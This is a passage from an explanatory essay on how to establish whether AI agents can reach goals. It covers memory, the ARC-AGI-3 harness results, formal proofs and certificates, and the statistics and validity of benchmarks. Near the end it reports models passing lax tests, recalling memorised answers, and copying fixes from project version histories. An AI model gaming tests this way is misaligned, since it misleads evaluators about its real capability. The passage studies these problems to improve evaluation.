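The search also requires a little memory, because a robot that dials the numbers in order has to remember the last one it tried. If it forgets even that and its program is deterministic, it has the same information before every try, so it dials the same number forever. Dialing at random avoids this, but after 100,000 random tries the robot has only a 63% chance of having opened the safe, and no number of tries makes success certain. If the dial stays where the robot left it, however, the dial can serve as memory, because the robot can read the last number from it and add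 one.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Informative feedback, recoverable errors, enough time and retained memory are also what one has to assume to prove that a learner will succeed. Suppose an agent doesn't know the rules of its environment but has a list of N candidate sets of rules. Assume the following:

- The true rules are on the list, and they involve no chance.
- The agent sees the complete state after every action and recognises the goal.
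- Under every candidate, and from every state the agent may get into, some sequence of at most L actions leads to the goal.
- The agent remembers which candidates it has ruled out, and it can work out a shortest plan under any candidate.

Then the agent can always reach the goal within this limit:

`number of actions ≤ N × L`

The agent picks a candidate and follows a plan that would reach the goal if that candidate were true. If every action has the predicted result, the plan ends at the goal. Otherwise, the agent crosses the candidate off and makes a new plan from wherever it is. The true rules never make a false prediction, so the agent crosses off at most N − 1 candidates before it succeeds, and it takes at most L actions on each plan.

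For the safe, N is 100,000 and L is 1, which gives the 100,000 tries of the full search. A permanent lockout violates the third assumption, because after three errors no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Dumbie's case also violates it, because one of Dumbie's candidates is that the button does nothing, in which case pressing it will never open the door. Dumbie may well succeed, but nobody can guarantee it from what Dumbie knows.

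An agent that knows these assumptions hold can follow the proof before it acts. It therefore has epistemic ability before learning anything about the true rules, just as the traveller may have it without knowing the route.

In practice, the hardest assumption to meet is that the agent has a complete list of candidate rules. A language model that opens an unfamiliar program has no such list, and the true rules may be ones it would never think of. The list also grows quickly, because thirty independent yes-or-no questions about the rules produce more than a billion candidates. The limit is pessimistic when one experiment can rule out many candidates at once, as a click from the lock does. If the environment involves chance, one surprising result may not rule out a candidate. The agent then has to repeat its actions, and one can usually prove only that it will probably succeed.

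### Two forks that look the same

Naumov and Tao extend their example of the roads to prosperity and death to show how forgetting takes away an ability. Two forks, u and v, look the same. The left road leads to prosperity from u, and the right road does from v. The agent starts at an earlier point, s, and reaches u by going left.

An agent that remembers going left knows that it is now at u, so it goes left again and reaches prosperity. But Naumov and Tao assume an agent without such memory, which knows only what its present state tells it. At u, this agent cannot rule out that it is at v, so it doesn't know which road to take. From s, it therefore doesn't know how to get to a place where it will know how to reach prosperity.

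Both agents travel the same roads and see the same things, so the forgetful agent lacks only a record of its own choice. A note reading "I went left" would be enough. A built-in rule to go left at every fork would also work, since it leads from s through u to prosperity. But at u, the forgetful agent would have to trust whoever chose the rule, because for all it knew the left road led to death.

### Learning the rules of a game by playing it

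*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether an agent can learn during an attempt. In each game, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. It knows from a short prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but it gets no explanation of the rules or of what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so knowledge of language or culture helps little. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the agent had to learn in earlier ones.

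These games meet most of the conditions for learning. The player sees the result of every action, and nothing moves while it thinks. Most mistakes are recoverable. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) reports that a player can restart the current level at any time, although the restart counts as an action. Blind search is unlikely to work, because the designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they accepted easier first levels. ARC Prize also limits how long an AI agent has to learn, stopping it once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human.

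The score measures efficiency, so 62.7% is not the share of games an agent won. For each completed level, ARC Prize divides a human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result, with a cap for agents that beat the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed on first contact. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people solved each one. The human baseline is the number of actions taken by a middling player among those who finished the level, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

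### One model, two kinds of memory

In March 2026 the best AI score on the semi-private games was 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the Standard harness, with only its own notes as memory, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, the harness that keeps its reasoning and condenses its history. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
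|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Extra thought before each move did not make up for what the model had lost since the previous one. In the Standard harness, though, more effort usually helped a great deal, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every turn. (Oddly, it did better with no reasoning than with a little.)

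Thinking cannot fully replace memory. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, proves that if two situations give a system identical inputs, further computation on those inputs cannot make it respond differently to them. If the situations are equally likely and require opposite answers, the system is right at most half the time. Naumov and Tao's forgetful agent is in this position at the forks. A game player that has forgotten what a switch does is better off because it can press the switch again, but doing so uses up an action and lowers its score.

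Astra did have a memory in the Standard harness and used it well, inventing a shorthand in which one line could record the turn, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. The Standard score therefore depends both on learning the game and on deciding what to write down before the rest disappears. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar difficulty until OpenAI changed the memory settings. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

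The parameters and the games were the same under both harnesses, so the gap between Astra's scores comes from how well the system learned, and used what it had learned, during the attempt, not from further training. The harnesses differ in more than one respect, so the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from keeping the reasoning and how much from condensing the history.

Whether Astra "can" learn these games then depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the bare model, it achieved both scores under different conditions, and on Harding and Sharadin's analysis, reliable success under one set of conditions is enough for it to have the ability. If the agent includes its harness, these are two agents, and one learns much better than the other. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The adapter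 seems closer to the human testers' conditions in one way, since people don't forget their reasons after every move. In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Anyone comparing models has to use the same harness for each. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in the model itself.

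Other models have since caught up with Astra's higher score. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't name the harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, is consistent with the adapter result, so the newer scores shouldn't be compared with 62.7%.

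The same table suggests that learning by acting is a separate skill from solving a puzzle when all the evidence is given. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from a few finished examples. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scores 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

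### Training that reveals and training that teaches

Further training can bring out an ability an agent already had or give it a new one. Suppose two language models both fail to tell a robot the combination of a safe, which is 34125. One has the number stored in its parameters but refuses to discuss safes, while the other was never trained on it. Engineers then train both models to answer questions about other safes, using examples that contain no information about this one. If the first model now answers 34125, the training has brought out an ability it already had, since the examples could not have supplied the number and a random guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right. If the engineers include the combination in the examples, the second model will probably answer correctly too, but only because the training supplied the number.

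The evaluator can check whether the training data contained a fact, but it is harder to check whether the data taught a skill. Suppose a model fails at addition, trains on fifty sums and then gets thousands of new ones right. The fifty examples did not contain the new answers, but they may have taught the model a general method. The evaluator can give the same examples to a similar model that is known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples are enough to teach addition, and the first model's improvement is no evidence that it could add before. If only the first model improves, it must have had something the other lacked, either the whole skill or a part of it that made the rest easy to learn.

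Often, the agent's existing knowledge and its training both contribute to its success. For example, a robot knows that the combination to a safe is 273 times 125 but cannot multiply. Engineers teach it to multiply using other numbers, and it opens the safe. The training created the skill, but the same training would not have enabled a robot that didn't know this fact to open the safe. In such cases, describing what the agent already had and what the training added is more informative than arguing over whether the ability was there all along.

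Training can also give an agent the ability to learn during later attempts. Training the robot on old combinations is useless for the safe whose owner pins a new random combination to the wall every morning. Training it to read the wall will help every day, even though the training data never contain the number it needs.

A harness can also give an agent knowledge. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people had made. In a less extreme case, researchers built harnesses for three of the public games, and ARC Prize tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could read the grid and use the controls well when given the right handcrafted strategy. The knowledge of that strategy came from the researchers.

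An agent can appear to learn during an attempt when earlier training had already taught it most of what it needed. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its older benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct mapping from numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark. Developers can also have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until the test leaves it little to work out. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones.

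That precaution makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the near-perfect scores of late 2026, but it doesn't exclude training on a wide range of invented games in the same format. Someone who only needs the private games solved can ignore that possibility, but a company that wants to use one of these models on unfamiliar software needs to know how much the model learned while playing. The final score doesn't separate that from what the model had learned before the first move.

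## Proving that an agent can reach a goal

A proof can cover every situation the agent may meet, while a test covers only the attempts that somebody has run. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the task and not directly to the task itself.

*A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) lists what such a model contains: the possible states of the environment, the available actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, the observations the agent can receive and when it receives them, an initial state and a goal. A proof takes all of this as given, so it shows only that the agent will reach the goal, or reach it with at least a certain probability, if the environment works as the model describes.

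### Some agent, this agent and the program it runs

The robot in the lava problem starts on one of squares 1 to 4 and has to reach square 3, where it stays, without entering the lava on square 5. Suppose it has no sensor and its program is "right, right, right".

With a deadline of two moves, an agent that can see which square it is on could succeed from every start, but this robot could not. A proof that some agent could succeed therefore doesn't show that this robot could. With three moves, this robot has a working strategy it can follow, "left, right, right", but its actual program takes it from square 4 straight into the lava, so proving that this strategy exists doesn't show that the robot will use it.

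Computer scientists use the term *agent design problem* for roughly this question: given an environment and a task, is there an agent that is guaranteed to accomplish the task (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003, *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*)? In the basic version, an agent is any rule that assigns an action to every possible history of states and actions, so it observes the full state and remembers the whole history. A positive answer shows that a strategy exists. Laurence and colleagues point out that the agent may still be impossible to build, because it might need too much memory or too much computation at each step.

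They therefore ask the same question about more limited agents. A *reactive* agent chooses its action from the current state alone, and a *k-reactive* agent from the last k states and the actions between them. An *oblivious* agent considers only how many actions it has taken, like a robot that follows "left, right, right". A reactive agent's program is a table with one action for each state, while a program that uses the whole history may be exponentially long. But an agent with memory can accomplish some tasks that no reactive agent can. If the agent sees only part of the state, it must also choose the same action in situations it cannot tell apart.

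Checking a program that already exists is a separate problem called agent verification, which Wooldridge and Dunne study in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification* (2001). Verifying a robot involves both logical decisions and continuous movement. The standard models that combine the two scale poorly as the decisions become more complex, so *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for analysing the decision-making component. A proof about that component might show that a robot always decides to press the button when it believes the door is closed. It would not establish that the belief is true or that the arm hits the button.

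### Deriving a plan and checking every case

If the robot can see which square it is on, a planner can work backwards from the goal. It starts with a set containing only square 3, then repeatedly adds every square from which some move leads into the set. It adds squares 2 and 4 first, then square 1. It never adds square 5, because the robot cannot leave the lava. The result proves that the robot can reach the goal from every square in the set, and also provides a plan, in which the robot always moves to a square that was added earlier. If actions can have several outcomes, the planner adds a square only when some action there has all its possible outcomes in the set. With finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing, so the calculation always ends.

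If the robot has no sensor, the planner has to keep track of all the squares where the robot might be:

`{1, 2, 3, 4} → left → {1, 3} → right → {2, 3} → right → {3}`

After the third move, the only possible position is the goal, which proves that the plan works from every start. But the planner now searches through sets of squares instead of single squares. Five squares have 31 non-empty sets, and fifty squares have more than a quadrillion. Partial observation therefore makes a proof take more computation, although many of those sets may never come up in a particular problem.

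A computer can check the robot's actual program by following it from all four starts. It finds the failure from square 4 and reports that run as a counterexample, which shows the engineers what to fix. *Model checking* applies this idea to much larger finite models. The checker explores every state that the program can reach and records those it has visited, so it can also handle programs that loop.

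A model checker can also determine whether a strategy exists. For the logic of knowledge and strategies that Belardinelli proposes, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. It grows far faster with the complexity of the question, especially if the question contains repeated switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". But strategies in this logic can depend on facts hidden from the agent, so these running times are for an easier problem than finding a strategy the agent could follow.

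### Computing the probability of success

Few real tasks come with certainty. Suppose an agent has to install an update on a server. Each try succeeds with probability 0.80, fails recoverably with probability 0.15 and breaks the server for good with probability 0.05. After a recoverable failure the agent is back where it started and tries again. If x is the probability that it eventually succeeds, then

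`x = 0.80 + 0.15x, so x = 0.80 / 0.85 = 94.1%`

The agent succeeds on its first try 80% of the time. Another 15% of the time it fails but can try again with the same odds, and in the remaining 5% breakage prevents another try. Its probability of eventually succeeding, x, is therefore 0.80 / 0.85, or 94.1%. If breakage and recoverable failure each have probability 0.10, x falls to 0.80 / 0.90, or 88.9%. The first try is equally likely to succeed in both cases, so counting only first tries would not reveal the difference.

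| Success on one try | Recoverable failure | Breakage | At most two tries | No limit on tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 92% | 94.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 88% | 88.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 74% | 96.2% |

The last row describes a more cautious method, which often makes no progress but seldom does damage. It is the best of the three if the agent may keep trying, and the worst if it has only two tries. A proof therefore has to use the limits in the success condition.

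Suppose the agent can choose before each try between the method in the first row and the cautious one. Its best probability of success then satisfies

`x = max(0.80 + 0.15x, 0.50 + 0.48x)`

The solution is 96.2%, which the agent achieves by always being cautious. If its program always uses the faster method, the actual agent's chance of reaching the goal is still 94.1%. Larger models have one such equation for every state, and probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM solve these equations together.

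The calculation assumes that the chance of each outcome is the same on every try. If the recoverable failures come from a full disk that the agent never clears, every retry fails the same way and x is only 80%. The calculation also assumes that the agent can tell when it may try again.

### Certificates for learned controllers

A controller that flies a drone deals with infinitely many positions and speeds, so no computer can check them one by one or solve an equation for each. Engineers look instead for a *certificate*, a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions that guarantee success. For a controller that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, a simple version has these conditions:

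- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least β in every unsafe state, where β is greater than 1.
- Until the system reaches the target or an unsafe state, V falls by at least some fixed amount per step on average.

A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and never rises on average has at most a 1/β chance of ever reaching β. Because V keeps falling by a fixed amount on average, the system also cannot wander forever without arriving somewhere. So

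`P(reach the target and avoid the unsafe states) ≥ 1 − 1/β`

The server update shows how this works. Let V be 1 while the agent is ready to try, 0 once it has installed the update and 16 if the server is broken. After one try, the average value of V is

`0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 0.95`

This is less than 1, so V satisfies the conditions with β = 16, and the agent succeeds with probability at least 93.75%. The true probability is 94.1%. If V were 10 for a broken server, the conditions would still hold but would guarantee only 90%. A good controller can therefore get a low guarantee because the certificate is poor.

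*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same bound for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, and trains a neural network to serve as V. It doesn't matter how the network arrived at V, provided that somebody then checks the conditions over the whole range of states. A sample of even a million states could miss a small region where V rises. Existing controllers, especially deep neural networks, often don't achieve a high enough probability, and engineers then retrain them without knowing what to change. The paper instead trains the controller and the certificate together, so that the certificate's conditions guide changes to the controller.

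Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, start from the fact that existing searches for certificates scale poorly to large or continuous state spaces. Reinforcement learning already estimates a *value function*, the total reward that an agent can expect from each state, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Abate and colleagues prove that with a suitable reward this function contains a certificate. If the agent receives 1 for every step it spends at the goal, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), and the certificate is the shortfall from that maximum:

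`W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)`

Here V is the value function. Suppose that updates can never break the server, so that each try succeeds with probability 0.80 and otherwise lets the agent try again. With γ = 0.9, V is 10 once the update is in place and 8.78 before. W is therefore 1.22 at the start and averages 0.24 after one try, so it falls as a certificate must.

This certificate shows that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1, a stronger guarantee than a bound such as 93.75%. No such certificate exists for an agent that might break the server. The theorem also requires a limit on the expected time to reach the goal. It applies to many goals besides reaching a state once, such as repeatedly returning to a charger.

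Abate and colleagues tested the theorem in a grid world where moves have partly random results. They calculated the value functions from the known probabilities, checked the certificate conditions and confirmed the probabilities of success with PRISM. The experiments support the theorem, but they fall far short of verifying a large learned agent. The grid was finite, so PRISM could calculate the probabilities of success without a certificate, and the value functions were exact. A value function learned from experience is only approximate, so its certificate might fail the check even if the agent is good. The theorem also holds for continuous state spaces, where certificates would be most useful, but the experiments didn't cover them.

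### How the cost of a proof grows

Working backwards from the goal is fast if the agent sees the state and the next state depends only on the current state and action. It becomes hard when the next state depends on the whole history, as when a website blocks an account after a certain pattern of requests. A modeller can record the history in the state, but twenty yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by more than a million.

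Stewart, in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, describes such tasks as games in which the environment makes the task as difficult as possible for the agent. With a limit on the number of actions, the agent design problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and nobody knows a fast general method for it. Stewart proves this holds even when the environment has three states and the agent has two actions. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories, which at least doubles with each step. Dunne and Wooldridge had earlier found that the basic problem of verifying a given agent is also PSPACE-complete.

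Restricting the agent does not always make the problem tractable. Laurence and colleagues show that the design problem is easier for reactive agents if actions can have several outcomes, but still intractable under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. If every action has a single outcome, the restriction does not change the complexity class. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) finds that verifying a team is intractable in general, even when its members are identical, follow simple reflexes, see everything and make no errors in sensing or movement.

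These results concern the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. Stewart notes that programs for certain NP problems cope well with quite large practical examples, but he considers PSPACE-complete problems beyond such programs.

### Questions that no algorithm can always answer

Some questions about ability are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly answer every case of such a question, however long it runs. One is whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold when there is no limit on the number of steps. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* traces this to the agent acting over an infinite or indefinite period with only probabilistic information about the state.

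The agent that installs the update avoids the second condition because it knows after each try whether it has succeeded, can try again, or has broken the server. One equation is therefore enough. If it received only unreliable hints, its estimate of the probability that the server is broken might go from 5% to 7% to 6.3%, and so on without ever repeating. A model with three states can thus lead to infinitely many states of information. A fixed deadline removes the difficulty in principle, because a finite model then allows only finitely many plans, and a computer could evaluate them all.

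The exact threshold also matters. According to *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014), an algorithm can always determine whether some policy can reach a goal state in an ordinary model with partial observation. It only needs to consider which outcomes are possible, not compare their precise probabilities.

Whether a team can achieve a goal can be undecidable even when no probabilities are involved. In *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, Dima and Ţiplea (2011) consider two players who each see part of the state, remember everything they have seen and try to keep the system out of an error state forever. For any program of a standard simple kind, they construct a game that the two players can win exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether the team has a winning strategy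 would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The construction relies on histories that the players cannot tell apart. Each player must act the same way after two histories that look the same to him, but the two players confuse different pairs of histories. The first player's action in one history therefore constrains his action in another, which constrains the second player's action in a third. This chain makes successive steps of the game represent successive steps of the program. Because the winning strategies themselves are fairly easy to compute, Dima and Ţiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to the players' imperfect information.

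The problem is decidable for a class of games with hierarchical observation, in which the players can be ranked so that each one sees at least as much as the next. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove this in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*. A designer might create such a ranking between two software agents by letting one read everything the other sees.

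### When the model is wrong

A valid proof can give a false impression of what an agent will do if one of its premises is false. Suppose an engineer assumes a breakage rate of 5% and proves that the update succeeds with a probability of at least 93%. On the real server the breakage rate is 10%, recoverable failures make up another 10%, and the agent succeeds only 88.9% of the time. With these true figures, the certificate that used V = 16 for a broken server would fail the check, because V would rise from 1 to an average of 1.70.

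Engineers can guard against errors of this kind by proving the result for a range of values. If each try has at least an 80% chance of succeeding and at most a 10% chance of breaking the server, the agent has at least an 88.9% chance of eventually succeeding. Someone still has to show that the true values lie within the range, usually with statistical estimates from real runs. A range also doesn't help if the model omits a possibility, such as an update that reports success but leaves the old version in place.

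*Lifeworld Analysis* explains why models often work even though they simplify. An agent deals with a *functional environment* that is simpler than its full material surroundings, because certain conventions and regularities are stable or the agent actively maintains them. An office robot may need no model of where people might leave the key to the safe, because everyone always puts it back in the same drawer. A proof that the robot can open the safe then depends on this habit. If a new employee takes the key home, the proof no longer applies, even though the robot and its program haven't changed.

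### Why language-model agents remain out of reach

These methods do not yet extend to open-ended language-model agents. An agent that books flights may have to deal with any airline's website, pages that change during the attempt, and people who answer its messages. Nobody has a model that gives the possible results of each action in such an environment. The success condition is also hard to formalise, unless it can be reduced to something like a single entry in a database.

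The language model itself is another obstacle. Its parameters define a precise function, but that function has too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different contexts of 1,000 tokens. A proof would need a simpler description of what the model does across all relevant contexts, and would then have to connect that description to progress towards the goal.

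Proving something about the software around the model is much easier. A short program in the harness could block any payment above 200 euros, and an engineer could verify that it does so whatever text the model produces. This would prove that the agent respects one limit in the success condition, but not that it can book anything.

A harness can also let the language model propose a plan and have a separate program check it before the agent acts, much as McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program checks a proof that somebody else has found. This works for tasks that can be modeled precisely, such as moving containers around a simulated warehouse. If the plan passes, the check proves that it will reach the goal in the simulation, but not that the language model will find a plan for the next task.

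## Showing ability by trial runs

An evaluator who runs an agent in its real environment, or in a working copy of it, does not need the mathematical model that a proof relies on. But a trial run shows only whether the agent passed or failed that time, and people want to know how it will do at other times.

An evaluator who concludes that an agent can book flights because it passed a test may be wrong for several reasons. The written success condition may omit something travellers need, or the grader may have misapplied it. The agent may have seen the answer in training or been lucky. The test may also have used a simpler website or a larger budget than the agent will have in actual use. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) names two of the requirements for a sound test. A test has *task validity* if agents complete the task exactly when they have the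 capability in question, and *outcome validity* if the evaluation records a success exactly when the agent has completed the task.

### How much a record of successes supports

Luck is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because the evaluator can run the test again. An agent with reliability r succeeds in all of ten independent runs with probability r¹⁰. This is 5% when

`r¹⁰ = 0.05, so r = 0.741`

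Ten successes in ten runs give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 74% on an agent's reliability, because an agent with a lower reliability would succeed in all ten less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who always calculates the bound this way will set it above the agent's true reliability at most one time in twenty.

| Record | Reliability it supports (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | at least 5% |
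| 3 in 3 | at least 37% |
| 9 in 10 | at least 61% |
| 10 in 10 | at least 74% |
| 59 in 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 in 299 | at least 99% |

A single success provides almost no evidence of reliability, and it takes hundreds of runs to show that an agent is highly reliable. The runs must also be independent. If the first run leaves a correct reservation in the database, the next nine may pass even if the agent does nothing.

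Evaluators often report two other measures. They write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k do. These can be very far apart for the same agent:

| Measure | Value at 50% reliability | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | One attempt succeeds half the time |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | Ten attempts almost certainly include a success |
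| pass^10 | 0.1% | Ten attempts almost never all succeed |

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, treats at least one success in three runs as a sign of capability and three successes in three as a sign of reliability. Many models score only a third to a half as high on the second measure. Capability in this sense requires only that the agent's search sometimes finds a solution. The agent need not know that the solution works, so a high pass@k (the rate of at least one success in k runs) does not establish epistemic ability.

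A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise a successful attempt. A robot that opens a safe on one try in ten is useful if its owner can let it keep trying, because anyone can see when the door opens. An agent that books the right flight once in ten attempts, however, may leave the traveller with nine wrong tickets.

Developers may also take a gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a reason for more training, since the agent already produces good solutions some of the time. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), however, pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent will achieve after training. The paper gives the standard way to estimate pass@k from N runs with c successes:

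`estimated pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)`

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 21 contain two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. The estimate is right on average, but it can be very rough for a single task. With ten runs and k = 10, one success gives an estimate of 100%, but an agent that succeeds 10% of the time has only a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

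An average over many tasks also doesn't show how much an agent's reliability varies from task to task. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. They reset the databases before every attempt and checked them afterwards for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, so there must be many tasks it does very reliably and others it usually fails.

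The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Opus 5's success rate on single attempts is only 15 points higher, but it succeeded on every attempt at more than four times as many tasks, which matters to a company that wants to hand over a task and stop checking.

### Tests that reject correct work

More runs do not help if the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. An agent gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. By early 2026 the best scores had nearly stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

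OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) audited the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem is to write a tool that reads a certain kind of annotation in Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests come from a repair that fixed three.

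These faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems. An agent that did exactly what the descriptions asked but failed all 82 would score about 84%, so faulty tests may explain much of the gap between the best models' scores and a perfect score. But OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, which made it more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately from the agents, and their verdicts classed 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. This time some tests were too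 strict, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Lax testing was the main fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would have earned a model at most 72.6 points by the agents' count, or 65.9 by the engineers'. So at least 8 to 14 points of the top score came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The models must have passed lax tests, guessed unstated requirements, or known the answers.

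### Graders that make mistakes

The tests in these benchmarks are programs, which return the same result every time. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that such a grader can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, and that there is no second grader to check it against. The reference answer may also be wrong. Reviewers of *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live online tools, judged 99% of its questions valid but only 79% of its reference answers fully correct. Comparing an agent's answers with these would wrongly fail it on about one task in five, so the benchmark grades the effects of the agent's actions instead. Even so, 104 of its 750 tasks had references that did not reproduce their own effects. Excluding these tasks raised every model's score for succeeding on all three attempts by about six points but did not change the ranking, which shows that a comparison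 of models can hold even when faults in the benchmark make each model's score wrong.

Language models can grade work that no simple program can check, but their verdicts vary. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), up to one verdict in six changed when the same model graded the same work again. These changes largely cancelled out in the scores, and the choice of grading model mattered much more. A grader that saw only the agent's account of its work gave nearly everything full marks. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own family's output.

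If a grader's mistakes are random and rare, the evaluator can correct for them. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts. An agent with reliability r then passes with probability r + 0.1(1 − r), and ten passes in ten runs support a reliability of at least 71% instead of 74%. Such a correction doesn't help when the grader always accepts a certain kind of failure, because an agent that always fails in that way will pass every run, however many there are.

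### Answers the agent had already seen

OpenAI's first audit also found that models had been trained on some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

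To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official repairs, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited one problem and its repair when given only the problem's identification number. Recalling a repair does not prove that a model relied on it in the test, but OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

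An agent can also pass a test by finding the answer in the test environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

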